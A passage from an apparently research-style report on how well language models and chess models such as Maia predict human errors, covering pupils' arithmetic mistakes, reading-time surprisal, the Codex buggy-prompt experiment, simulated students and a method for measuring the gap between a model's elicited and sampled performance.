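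On average, the models solved 65.7% of the problems correctly. They predicted 56.1% of the pupil's answers when the second problem had the same form as the first, but only 40.5% when the form was different. Including the pupil's working raised the 40.5% to 46.5%. Accuracy was only 32.3% when the prompt described the misconception in words and asked the model to play the pupil, instead of giving an example. Chen and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the poor predictions, because the training data contain far more correct reasoning than consistently faulty reasoning, and because instruction tuning encourages models to correct misconceptions.

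In this test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b predicted 77.1% of the wrong answers when the form of the problem stayed the same, but it solved only 65.0% of the problems correctly. So for some problems, it could apparently produce the pupil's answer without being able to produce the right one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the ease of copying a local pattern. The model predicted only 56.9% of the wrong answers when the form changed, which supports their explanation.

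Real pupils are much harder to predict than programs. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) released 1.7 million answers by 5,000 pupils to about 3,400 mathematics problems, and tested four language models on predicting a pupil's next answer from her earlier work. The models predicted the exact answer 35.5% to 44.3% of the time, but only 3.7% to 13.5% of the time when the pupil's answer was wrong.

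The second range is a poor measure of how well a model predicts errors, however bad it looks. A predictor with the exact answer frequencies for 52 − 38, but no information about the pupil, would always guess 14. It would be right for about 70% of pupils and would never predict a pupil's wrong answer. Scoring only the best guess ignores whether the model gave 26 a probability of 20% or 0.2%, a difference of 4.6 nats in the loss when a pupil answers 26.

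Worden and colleagues also tested whether models could predict if a pupil would be right or wrong. The best model was correct 56.2% of the time, while always predicting "right" scored 51.3%. Giving the models 400 earlier answers instead of 50 brought no consistent improvement. The models barely used the pupil's record, to which the table above attributes much of the gain. They did somewhat better at predicting pupils in general. Given a multiple-choice problem and its correct answer, they picked the most popular wrong option 47.9% of the time, against 35.8% by chance, but did worse than chance at picking the least popular. These results suggest that the models can identify some common errors but have little ability to predict which pupils will make them.

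Diagnosing errors also gets harder as the number of possible explanations grows. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* cites work on another large set of pupils' answers, in which language models' diagnoses became much less accurate as the list of candidate misconceptions got longer.

These tests asked models questions in words, and most of the models had been trained to follow instructions. A better test of what next-token training teaches about errors would measure the probability a base model gives to each answer that pupils wrote. Chess offers a close equivalent, because game records contain both the blunders and the players' ratings.

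### Typos, fallacies and mistaken beliefs

Misspellings fall into all three classes. "Definately" is systematic, since many people spell the word by ear. A predictor can give it a high probability by using the word's pronunciation and evidence that the author spells other words by ear. A typist who habitually types "teh" makes an idiosyncratic error, which becomes easy to predict after she has made it twice in the same text.

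Hitting the key next to the right one is a random slip, but the keyboard layout makes the wrong letter partly predictable. The letter *g* has six neighbors on a standard English keyboard. A predictor that uses this fact can narrow 25 wrong letters down to six, which saves 1.4 nats per typo if every typo lands on a neighbor. If one keystroke in a hundred goes wrong, the saving is 0.014 nats per keystroke, and the predictor still can't tell which keystroke will go wrong. Published measurements of how well language models predict typing errors are hard to find, so these figures illustrate the incentive to learn the layout but don't show what any model has learned.

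Fallacies are mostly systematic. For example, people often accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, since cats also need water and the same reasoning would make them flowers. Psychologists call this error belief bias, which *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025) defines as the tendency to accept conclusions that fit one's prior beliefs, whether or not the logic is valid. A model can emulate it without logic, just by estimating how believable the conclusion is. To predict a mixed group of readers, the model also has to check whether the argument is valid, because some of those readers will check it too.

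Language models also show the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found it in most of the models tested. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) tested people and models in similar experiments, and found that an argument's logical form affected the accuracy of both, though by different amounts. A model that accepts the argument about roses may have picked up the human habit, or it may simply reason badly. Because these studies asked the models to judge the arguments themselves, they don't show how accurately the models would predict people's answers.

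Mistaken beliefs are perhaps the easiest human errors to predict, because the person making the error is only recalling something false. A writer who thinks that people use only 10% of their brains will say so when the subject comes up. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on popular misconceptions like this one. It called false answers that repeat them imitative falsehoods, and said that larger models were unlikely to fix the problem. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people.

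That result is now out of date. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the opposite ordering for myths about psychology. Most released models have now had further training, which can reward true answers, so the reversal doesn't show that the 2021 reasoning about prediction was mistaken. A larger base model should still estimate more accurately how often people repeat a myth.

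### Larger models and human readers

Psychologists can also compare a model's predictions with people's by measuring reading times, because readers spend longer on words they don't expect. A word's surprisal is the model's log loss on it, so researchers can check whether readers slow down on the words where the model's loss is highest.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that, in two families of models, the better a model predicted text, the worse its surprisal fitted reading times. For names, the reading times predicted from the larger models' surprisal were too short. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) traced most of this mismatch to rare words, which large models predict far more accurately than people can.

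The finding has held up well in English. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) reproduced it in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* with models whose training data had almost no overlap with the test passages, so the larger models hadn't simply memorized them. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends it from reading times to brain scans.

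The tendency of larger models to fit reading data worse is less general than it first appeared. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of model on the same Chinese text and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. The largest model fitted worst by every measure on encyclopedia-style passages, and the largest models fitted worse than mid-sized ones on news reports. But on a detective novel, fit improved with size throughout. Genre could explain the difference, but one novel is not enough to tell.

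The cause is also in dispute. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, point out that the eye usually leaves a word within 250 milliseconds, before the brain has fully processed the preceding words. They propose that reading speed therefore reflects simple statistics about the last word or two, which models learn early in training and later move beyond. In their experiments, models did fit reading times best at about the stage of training when their predictions most resembled such statistics. But Zhu and colleagues found that their largest model had moved equally far from these statistics on the novel and on the news reports, yet had lost at most 3% of its fit on the novel, compared with 24% to 41% on the news.

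If Michaelov and Levy are right, part of the mismatch comes from how eyes move and tells us little about what people would predict if they stopped to think. Even so, the better fit of some smaller models shows that a model can become less like a human reader as it gets better at predicting human text. This is consistent with the guessing game in which GPT-3 beat people at naming the next token. But the large models' advantage here comes from knowing rare words and names, not from working out right answers.

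The misfit may also be confined to the model's final output. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) took predictions from the intermediate layers of large models and found that they fitted human data as well as or better than the final ones. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cautions that this analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data, which tends to overstate the fit. If the result holds up, a large model forms something like a reader's expectation before it reaches a more accurate prediction.

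## Chess models trained on rated human games

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) could train on 182 million chess blunders from one website. By comparison, the set of pupils' answers that Worden and colleagues released has 1.7 million entries.

The researchers chose chess for three reasons. Computers have played better than any human since about 2005, so an engine (a chess-playing program) can identify the best move. Online chess sites record every move and the position in which the player made it. And every player, from beginners to the world champion, has a numerical rating.

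Most positions in the data occur only once, so a model usually can't predict a move by remembering what earlier players did. Lichess, the website the games come from, is also good at removing players who secretly use engines. A model trained on its games therefore has almost no superhuman play to copy, unlike a model trained on the games of the chess engine Stockfish.

### Ratings and blunders

In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives the score that each can expect, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Player A's expected score against player B is

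E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player rated 200 points higher than her opponent expects 0.76, and one rated 400 points higher expects 0.91. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was unexpected. Lichess uses a descendant of Elo called Glicko-2, which gives almost the same expected scores when both ratings are well established. The average Lichess rating in 2020 was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. Players have a separate rating for each speed of game, such as blitz (3 to 8 minutes per player) and rapid (8 to 15).

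McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measure how bad a move is by how much it lowers the player's chance of winning. They take Stockfish's score for the position, in hundredths of a pawn, and convert it to a winning probability based on how often Lichess players won from positions with that score. If the best move would give a player a 60% chance of winning and she plays one that leaves her with 45%, she loses 15 percentage points. They call a move that loses 10 points or more a blunder. By this measure, giving away a pawn is much more serious in a level game than in one that is already won.

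### From Maia to Maia-3

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's model, Maia, has the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself. But Maia learns to predict the move a human made instead of learning to pick strong moves. It receives the position and the last six moves by each side, and assigns a probability to every possible move. Maia comes in nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, from the 1100s to the 1900s. That is plenty of games, since Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, can go from random moves to superhuman play in 12 million games against itself.

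The test measured how often each network predicted the move a human played in games outside its training data. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the first few moves of each game, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. The Maia networks matched 46% to 53% of the moves, compared with 33% to 41% for Stockfish and at most 46% for Leela. Each Maia network did best on players rated near those it was trained on. The one trained on players rated in the 1100s was most accurate on players in the 1200s (50.8%), and the one trained on players in the 1900s was most accurate on players in that same band (52.9%).

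The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it looks. This makes it easier to beat but no better at predicting weak players' moves. Of the 15 versions of Stockfish tested, the strongest were the best at predicting players of almost every level, including much weaker ones. Limiting an engine's depth therefore doesn't reproduce weak human play, and a predictor has to learn it separately.

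Looking ahead can even make predictions worse. Engines like AlphaZero combine their network with tree search, which tries out moves and replies and favors the moves that lead to better positions. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, it correctly predicted 5 to 10 percentage points fewer human moves. Suppose that half of the players rated in the 1100s would take an undefended pawn, and that taking it loses a rook two moves later. The network can give the capture a 50% probability. A search finds the lost rook and rejects the capture, so it mispredicts the players who didn't look that far. This fits Kulveit's argument that a predictor gains little from ability that the people it predicts don't use. But the experiment let the search choose the move. A predictor could instead use the search to judge how hard the trap is to see and estimate how many players would fall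 into it.

Later work found ways to search without making the model match human moves less often. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, a model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text, and also predicts how long the human will think. Search raises the share of Allie's moves that match the human's only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

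*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine Maia networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. The model has 23 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and was trained on data from 169 million rapid games. It matched 53.3% of human moves on average across three skill groups, almost 2 percentage points more than the best single Maia network. Its perplexity, a measure of how many equally likely moves a model is in effect choosing between, was 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best Maia network. The corresponding log losses are about 1.40 and 1.54 nats per move.

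The rating input also makes the predictions more consistent across ratings. In one puzzle where the player can checkmate in one move, Maia-2 gives the mating move a probability of 22% for a player rated 1100, rising steadily to 45% at 1900. The separate Maia networks were erratic on the same puzzle. The one trained on players rated around 1100 found the mate, but the one trained on players rated around 1700 missed it. In a random sample of positions, Maia-2's probability for the best move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the Maia networks.

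Monroe, Eilender and colleagues released Maia-3, the most accurate of these models, in *Chessformer* (May 2026). Its network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. (The paper is unrelated to ChessFormer, a 2024 set of models that appears in the first test.) *Chessformer* compares the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games.

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
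| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 92 million in total | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

The comparison is probably a little unfair to Maia-2, which learned from rapid games. Tang and colleagues warn that rapid and blitz ratings aren't comparable, and that a player rated 1800 in rapid is significantly weaker than one rated 1800 in blitz.

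Maia-3 also takes as input the positions that led up to the current one. These have almost no bearing on which move is best under the rules of chess, but Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when the network was given the last seven positions. Giving it the last 31 brought no significant further gain. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had earlier found a gain of about 3 points from including recent moves. This is probably because earlier moves show what a player is planning and what she has already missed. If so, these networks are picking up information about the person as well as the position, as a good predictor should according to the second step of Yudkowsky's argument.

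No model will match close to 100% of human moves because, as Tang and colleagues note, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. The share of matched moves is also a crude measure because, like the scores for predicting pupils' answers, it counts only a model's best guess. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes the field for relying on it, since it misses the natural variability of human choices.

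### How predictable blunders are

Every model in these studies predicts bad moves less accurately than good ones. Tang and colleagues explain that people try to avoid mistakes, so their bad moves can be closer to random than their good ones. Good moves are also often obvious, such as recapturing after the opponent takes a piece.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained separate networks for a simpler task, predicting whether the next move would be a blunder. Half of the test moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time when it saw only the board, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's score for the position. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, the task was to predict whether more than 10% of players had blundered, and the best network was right 76.9%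 of the time.

They suggest that the second task is easier because grouping many decisions together reduces noise. One player's blunder may be a slip, but a position where many people blunder is probably hard for all of them. We would expect the second task to be easier if many blunders are systematic. However, the comparison isn't clean, because recurring positions come almost entirely from the beginning and end of the game.

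In a less noticed result from the supplement to their paper, they tried using the Maia networks to predict blunders, and the specialized networks did far better. Evidently a network can be good at predicting moves without being especially good at predicting blunders. This fits account B or C better than account A, in which the model represents the better move while predicting the worse one. But the paper doesn't explain how they used Maia to predict blunders, and a network may represent things that its outputs don't show.

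Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and the Maia network for players rated in the 1900s gave to the moves people played. Maia-2 gave higher probabilities to moves of every quality, and its advantage was largest for blunders and for errors, which they define as moves that lose 5 to 10 points of winning probability. Some of this advantage must come from comparing Maia-2 with only the 1900s network, because the test included weaker players and that network was not trained to predict their mistakes. But in a separate comparison, Maia-2 predicted moves more accurately than all the Maia networks across most of the range of move quality.

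Because most positions are new, these results count against the simplest form of account C, in which a model has learned only how often people have made a particular mistake. To put a high probability on a specific blunder in a new position, a network must have learned something general about what people overlook. It could predict the blunder by emulating a hasty player (account B) or by finding the refutation and estimating how likely the player is to miss it (account A), and move-matching can't distinguish between the two.

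### What knowing the player adds

Maia and its successors predict what players at a given level tend to do. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained Maia further on the games of individual players who had each played thousands. This raised the accuracy of move predictions by more than 4 percentage points on average, a larger gain than they had expected. The personal models predicted moves of every quality better than Maia did, including serious blunders.

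The personal models could also be used to identify who had played a set of games, by checking which model predicted the moves best. Given 100 games by one of 400 players, this method picked the right player 98% of the time. It also worked using only the players' mistakes, so a model can learn how mistakes vary from person to person, which are the idiosyncratic errors described in the previous section.

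Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their model, Maia4All, needs only 20 games from a new player. It starts from Maia-2, learns the styles of a selected group of players with long records, finds the one who most resembles the new player, and adapts that player's style to fit the new player. This raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%, while training Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games made almost no difference.

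The following comparison gives a rough idea of how much each kind of knowledge is worth.

| What the predictor takes into account | Moves matched without it | Moves matched with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is a human, not an engine | 44.5% | 51.4% | 7 |
| The player is rated above 2000, not in the 1100s | 45.9% | 53.2% | 7 |
| The player is rated below 1600, not in the 1900s | 48.5% | 51.5% | 3 |
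| Who the player is, from 20 games | 51.4% | 53.2% | 2 |
| Who the player is, from thousands of games | not comparable | not comparable | over 4 |

The first three rows come from the tests that Tang and colleagues ran for Maia-2. They compare the best engine's average with the best Maia network's, then one Maia network with another. The last two rows come from Maia4All and the personal models, which were tested on different players and positions, so the gains don't add up exactly. The gains also cover all moves, good and bad. Still, most of what these models capture about human play is common to many people. Modeling the individual adds a smaller gain and requires a record of that person's play.

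This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic on pupils' errors. But Maia4All also makes systematic and idiosyncratic errors harder to tell apart. It needs so few games because the new player resembles one it has already modeled, so some of what looks like a personal habit is common to a type of player. Under the procedure in the previous section, an error that many players of one type share is systematic.

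### A bot stronger than the players it learned from

The Maia networks also play on Lichess as bots. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* identifies the bot maia1 as the network trained on players rated in the 1100s. In *Neural Networks for Chess*, Klein (2022) describes playing against maia1 when its blitz rating was 1487.

The bot would easily beat the players it was trained to predict. If we take their rating as 1100, the difference is 387 points and the bot's expected score against them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−387/400)), or about 0.90. If we take 1150, the middle of the band, the expected score is 0.87.

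Other Lichess listings are similar to Klein's figure. Lichess has also listed the bot at 1459, and a copy of its page with slightly more playing time shows 1434. A player rated 1434 has an expected score of 0.87 against a player rated 1100. Luck can't explain this gap, because both pages give the bot more than 8,000 days of total playing time, a total it can reach because it often plays many games at once. A current rating is hard to find.

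Maia's networks are stronger than the players they learned from, at least partly because of how the bot picks its moves. Maia does no search and plays the move it gives the highest probability. It doesn't draw moves at random according to its probabilities, so its games aren't samples in the sense used here. If 20% of players in the 1100s would make a certain blunder and 50% would make a sound move, the bot makes the sound move every time. The Maia team gives this explanation in its notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, saying that each network makes the "average move" for its level.

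This kind of gap can arise even under account C. The bot can avoid a blunder by predicting that people play it less often than a better move, without representing it as a blunder. The rating of 1487 therefore shows that the network can play better than the people it predicts, but not that it computes good moves and leaves them out of its predictions.

Other differences between the bot and its models affect the gap too:

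- Maia's training data left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Its human models lose many games by rushing, but it never learned to play that way.
- The training data mixed ratings from different speeds of game. Since a given rapid rating indicates a weaker player than the same blitz rating, some of the people behind the 1100 network would have had blitz ratings below 1100. This makes the true gap larger.
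- People choose to play against the bot, so its rating depends on opponents who may not be typical.

Its strength is also uneven. Klein, who calls himself a weak player, beat it in 30 moves. Near the end, it captured a pawn instead of stopping a basic checkmate threat that he thinks most amateurs would have spotted. He attributes the mistake to its lack of calculation. One game proves little, but a rating is an average, so a network can be stronger overall than the humans it imitates and still miss things they would see.

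### What chess cannot show

The chess networks are much smaller than large language models. Maia-3, for example, has less than 1/2,000 of the parameters that the table lists for GPT-3.5. A small network has little room for abilities that don't improve its predictions much, so finding no hidden ability in Maia would be only weak evidence that large language models have none. A positive result in Maia would be more informative about larger models.

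Chess is also a closed domain with fixed rules, where both players can see the whole board and an engine can grade every move. Most blunders come from failing to notice something. Few come from having learned something false, as when a writer repeats a popular myth. Results from chess therefore apply best to reasoning errors, such as arithmetic mistakes, and less well to mistaken beliefs.

All three generations of Maia learned to predict the winner of the game as well as the next move, and Maia-2 also learned to list the legal moves. Training a network to predict the winner directly encourages it to evaluate positions. If researchers find such evaluations when they probe the internal states of Maia-2 or Maia-3, learning to predict blunders may not be the cause.

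Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive the player's rating as an input. Ordinary text includes no rating, so a language model has to estimate the author's skill from the writing. Chess-GPT, a language model trained on written game records, is closer to this situation because it has to estimate the players' skill from their moves.

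## Fixing a baseline and a definition of hidden capability for language models

Chess has a rating scale that covers both people and programs, and engines that can identify the best move. Language has neither, so before testing whether a language model can do more than it shows, an evaluator has to define what it means for a model to have a capability that its samples don't show. She also has to check that the samples are about as good as the work of the people the model learned to predict. If she skips either step, almost any result can seem to confirm a suspicion of hidden capability.

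### What it means to be capable of a task

OpenAI's researchers needed such a definition in 2021 for Codex, a language model they had fine-tuned on Python code. They expected Codex to follow confused code with more confused code even if it could write better, because its training rewarded it for matching what programmers had written. An appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a model as capable of a task if it meets either of these conditions:

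- Someone can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, by altering its internals, or by some other technique that draws on abilities already in the model and doesn't add new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without doing this one.

Yudkowsky's argument relies on the second condition. A model that reliably predicts "101" or "103" after "10403" must be able to factor. The condition is harder to meet for errors, because a model can predict that a pupil will answer 52 − 38 with 26 without being able to get 14. In the earlier example, though, reaching the lowest losses on a whole class required the right method as well as the bug. An evaluator who measured such a low loss could infer that the model can subtract if she knew that nothing else could predict the class so well. This is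 easy to know about an invented class but hard with real text.

The first condition is more practical but vague about what counts as adding an ability. A few thousand worked examples, far less data than the original training used, could teach a model to subtract. The definition excludes this case but doesn't include a way to recognize it, so the fourth test has to provide one. Repeated sampling has a similar problem, because enough draws will produce a right answer by luck.

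OpenAI's researchers describe these conditions as sufficient, so a model could fail both and still have the ability if, for example, nobody has tried the right prompt. An evaluator can therefore use the conditions to show that a capability exists, but not that it's absent. If a model fails them, she can report only that the methods she tried didn't bring the capability out.

### Codex and the buggy examples

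The Codex experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. The researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each of 30 problems. They chose bugs that programmers commonly make, such as counting one step too many. These bugs usually let the program run but make its answer wrong. The researchers then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions were all correct in one condition and all buggy in the other.

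Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. The problems and the model were the same in both conditions, so the better results show what it was capable of. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

The gap between the two conditions grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which examines tasks where larger models do worse in some respect, points out that larger models wrote more correct code in both conditions, but improved more when the examples were correct. It attributes the widening gap to unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code tends to come before more buggy code, so a model that predicts more bugs after buggy code fits the data better, like Model B in the spelling example.

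Another possible explanation is that the buggy examples were so unlike the training data that they left the model temporarily unable to write good code. OpenAI's researchers think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because their training data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contains plenty of poor code. This is reasonable, though they didn't measure how unusual the examples were. Under either explanation, a better prompt brings out better code, so Codex had a latent capability. The experiment doesn't show whether Codex had worked out the correct code while it was writing the buggy version.

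The experiment also doesn't show that the capability was hidden behind human-level samples, because the researchers sampled the code at temperature 0.2 instead of 1 and did not include human programmers.

A later paper, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), shows that bad code in the prompt can also expose a real lack of ability. Four models were given half-finished programs to complete. Their first attempts passed the tests 41.1% to 54.9% of the time when the given code was sound, but only 0.5% to 3.1% of the time when it contained a potential bug. The drop is so steep because the models had to notice the bug in the program they were finishing and work around it. In some cases, the models' most common completions were the same with and without the bug, which means the models weren't imitating a careless programmer in response to it. In other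 cases, the completions changed a great deal but still failed, so the models may have detected the bug but been unable to work around it.

These results come from models trained almost entirely to predict existing code. Developers have since added reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for writing correct code however bad the preceding code is. The Codex result is therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 coding system will handle a buggy file. The experiment's design is still useful because it compares the same model on the same problems in two contexts.

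### Better at predicting, worse at writing

An evaluator has to choose what to compare before calling a model's samples human-level. She might start with prediction, which the model was trained to do. In the 2022 guessing game described earlier, people were far worse than even very small language models at naming the next token.

The same team also tried to estimate people's log loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed people the real next token beside another one, usually a plausible alternative generated by a small version of GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. In *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a blog post about the experiments, they report 1,640 such comparisons and conclude that people did worse than a toy model with two layers. They admit that the method is messy. It assumes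 that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, it lets people choose from only 11 answers, and it penalizes those who know the language well but are bad at expressing confidence in numbers. (The post gives GPT-3's accuracy in the guessing game as 49%, whereas the paper gives 56%. People are far behind in both.)

Other estimates of human prediction are no more precise. Claude Shannon's estimate from around 1950 corresponds to a loss of roughly 1.9 to 4.1 nats per token, which covers both excellent and poor predictors. Another figure, which suggested that people predict better than GPT-3, came from asking people how human various sentences sounded and then extending a curve far beyond the data.

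Critics objected that the contest was unfair to people. The model receives tokens directly and has trained on exactly this task, while a player must read a screen, think about unfamiliar fragments of words and click on an answer. The player's brain may be constantly predicting words without her being aware of the predictions. If so, her skill at reading and writing is better evidence of how well her brain predicts than her score in the game is. Defenders replied that a calculator is useful for arithmetic even though it doesn't have to read the numbers off a page.

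The game provides little evidence about the brain, as its critics rightly say. But GPT-2 still predicted better than people while writing worse. According to the blog post, this is partly because a predictor uses capacity on features that don't affect whether a text makes sense. Log loss therefore can't establish that samples are human-level. To establish that, the evaluator has to give people and the model the same problems and grade their finished answers the same way.

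### Simulated learners who know too much

An ordinary chatbot told to answer like a pupil may still give answers that a pupil wouldn't know. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked a model playing a six-year-old for the melting point of iron, and it answered 1,538 degrees Celsius.

Education researchers have studied this problem because they want to use simulated pupils to try out exam questions and train teachers. In *Using LLMs to simulate students' responses to exam questions*, Benedetto, Aradelli and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that told models to answer at a given level, and had to tune the prompts to each model. They found no direct correlation between the quality of a model's written reasoning and the accuracy of its simulation. In *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning*, Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues note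 that prompting a model to play students of different levels had matched real students' answers poorly. They improved the match by adding examples to the prompt.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar gave 11 models 489 questions from the US national school assessment for grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed models and pupils on a common scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. When not told which grade to imitate, strong general models outperformed the average pupil at every grade. Specifying a grade changed a model's performance, but they found no combination of model and prompt that matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

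The spread of scores can be as unrealistic as the average. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared simulated Norwegian fifth-graders with real ones on a reading test. The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly and their scores varied widely, while the simulated pupils were all nearly perfect. Random guessing got only 37.8% right, yet it matched the real pupils' distribution of scores more closely than the simulated pupils did.

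Guo, Shi and Li's 2026 paper *LLMs Are Too Smart to Be Average* is about controlling a model's proficiency. *Playing Dumb* cites it and work by Benedetto and colleagues as evidence that a simulation's accuracy depends on the model and the proficiency scale, and that simulated novices may still reason like experts.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call this the competence paradox and argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned. They suggest that expert knowledge still shapes the model's reasoning while it plays a novice. This resembles account A, in which the model represents the right answer while giving the wrong one, but they don't test this idea. Their requirements for a good simulation are more useful here. A simulated pupil should apply her misconception wherever it is relevant, her mistakes should follow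 from what she doesn't know, and she should perform at her usual level on everything else.

In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied how simulated pupils break these rules in conversation with teachers. One of their pupils had a misconception about subtraction with borrowing. They examined only conversations in which a human annotator had already found a departure from the assigned knowledge. In 66.9% of these departures in the subtraction task, the model used knowledge or a method that the pupil shouldn't have had. This is a share of the departures, so it doesn't measure how often they occur.

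Xu and colleagues asked the original model the teacher's last question from such cases again, without the conversation, and it departed from the subtraction pupil's knowledge 61.7% of the time. With the conversation included, it did so between 70% and 90% of the time. More capable models generally did better, so the problem may shrink. But a high reasoning setting didn't consistently help, and it made one model slightly worse in conversations.

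The baseline should be a base model sampled at temperature 1, because the question is whether training on human text alone produces samples that understate what a model can do. A model asked to play novices would be a bad baseline, even if it played them perfectly. It would make mistakes because someone had asked it to, so it would be no surprise that it could do better.

### How closely base models match people

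*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice by comparing three base models with further-trained versions of the same models. It used 59 questions about the economy from a US opinion survey. In one task, each model answered many times as a survey participant, and the researchers counted the answers. (The paper calls this emulation, which has a different meaning in this report.) In the other task, the model directly estimated what share of people would choose each answer. The table shows the average error, the share of responses that would have to change to match the survey.

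| Model | Answering as participants: base | Answering as participants: further trained | Estimating the shares: base | Estimating the shares: further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

The base models gave more realistic answers as participants, while the further-trained models were usually better at estimating the shares. Further training made the answers much more alike, and raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't fix this. The further-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, whereas the base models shrank them to about 70%.

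This supports using a base model, but it doesn't show that base models match people well. Splitting the responses evenly among the four options gives an average error of 27.1%, about the same as the base models' error when they answered as participants. On a second measure, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones, the base models beat the even split in 20 of 21 comparisons. Opinions have no right answers, so the study can't show whether a base model is as competent as the people it predicts. The evaluator still has to check that on her own problems.

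The prompt also affects the baseline, because a base model continues the kind of document the prompt resembles. If 52 − 38 appears in what looks like a textbook, the most likely continuation is 14, because textbooks are usually right, but the wrong answer 26 becomes more likely in what looks like a pupil's test. The prompt should therefore resemble the documents the human authors wrote, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing any scores.

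She should compare the wrong answers as well as the averages. A model that wrote 14 as often as the earlier class did, and random numbers otherwise, would match the class's average but not its errors.

Outsiders can take this baseline only when the developer releases the base model. The developers of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 have done so, but Grief-Albert and colleagues note that the base versions of frontier models aren't available.

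### Measuring the gap

With the baseline in place, the evaluator can calculate the gap:

gap = best elicited score − mean sample score

Both scores should be on the scale used for the human authors, such as percentage correct on a school test or a rating in chess. The mean sample score is the average over many unaltered samples, and the best elicited score comes from whichever elicitation method works best.

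Suppose the human authors are the class from the subtraction example, whose students average 70% on problems that require borrowing. A base model that predicts the class perfectly also averages 70%. If the best elicitation method raises the model's score to 98%, the gap is 28 points.

This large gap doesn't show that the model can do anything the pupils can't. A pupil who knows the method scores 90% on average, so imitating only those pupils would account for 20 of the 28 points. The other 8 points come from making fewer slips, which a pupil could also do by checking her work. To show that the model is more capable than the people it learned from, the evaluator has to compare its elicited score with the scores of the best human authors, on a test hard enough for them to make mistakes. Subtraction is too easy for this, and chess ratings are more suitable because they have no maximum.

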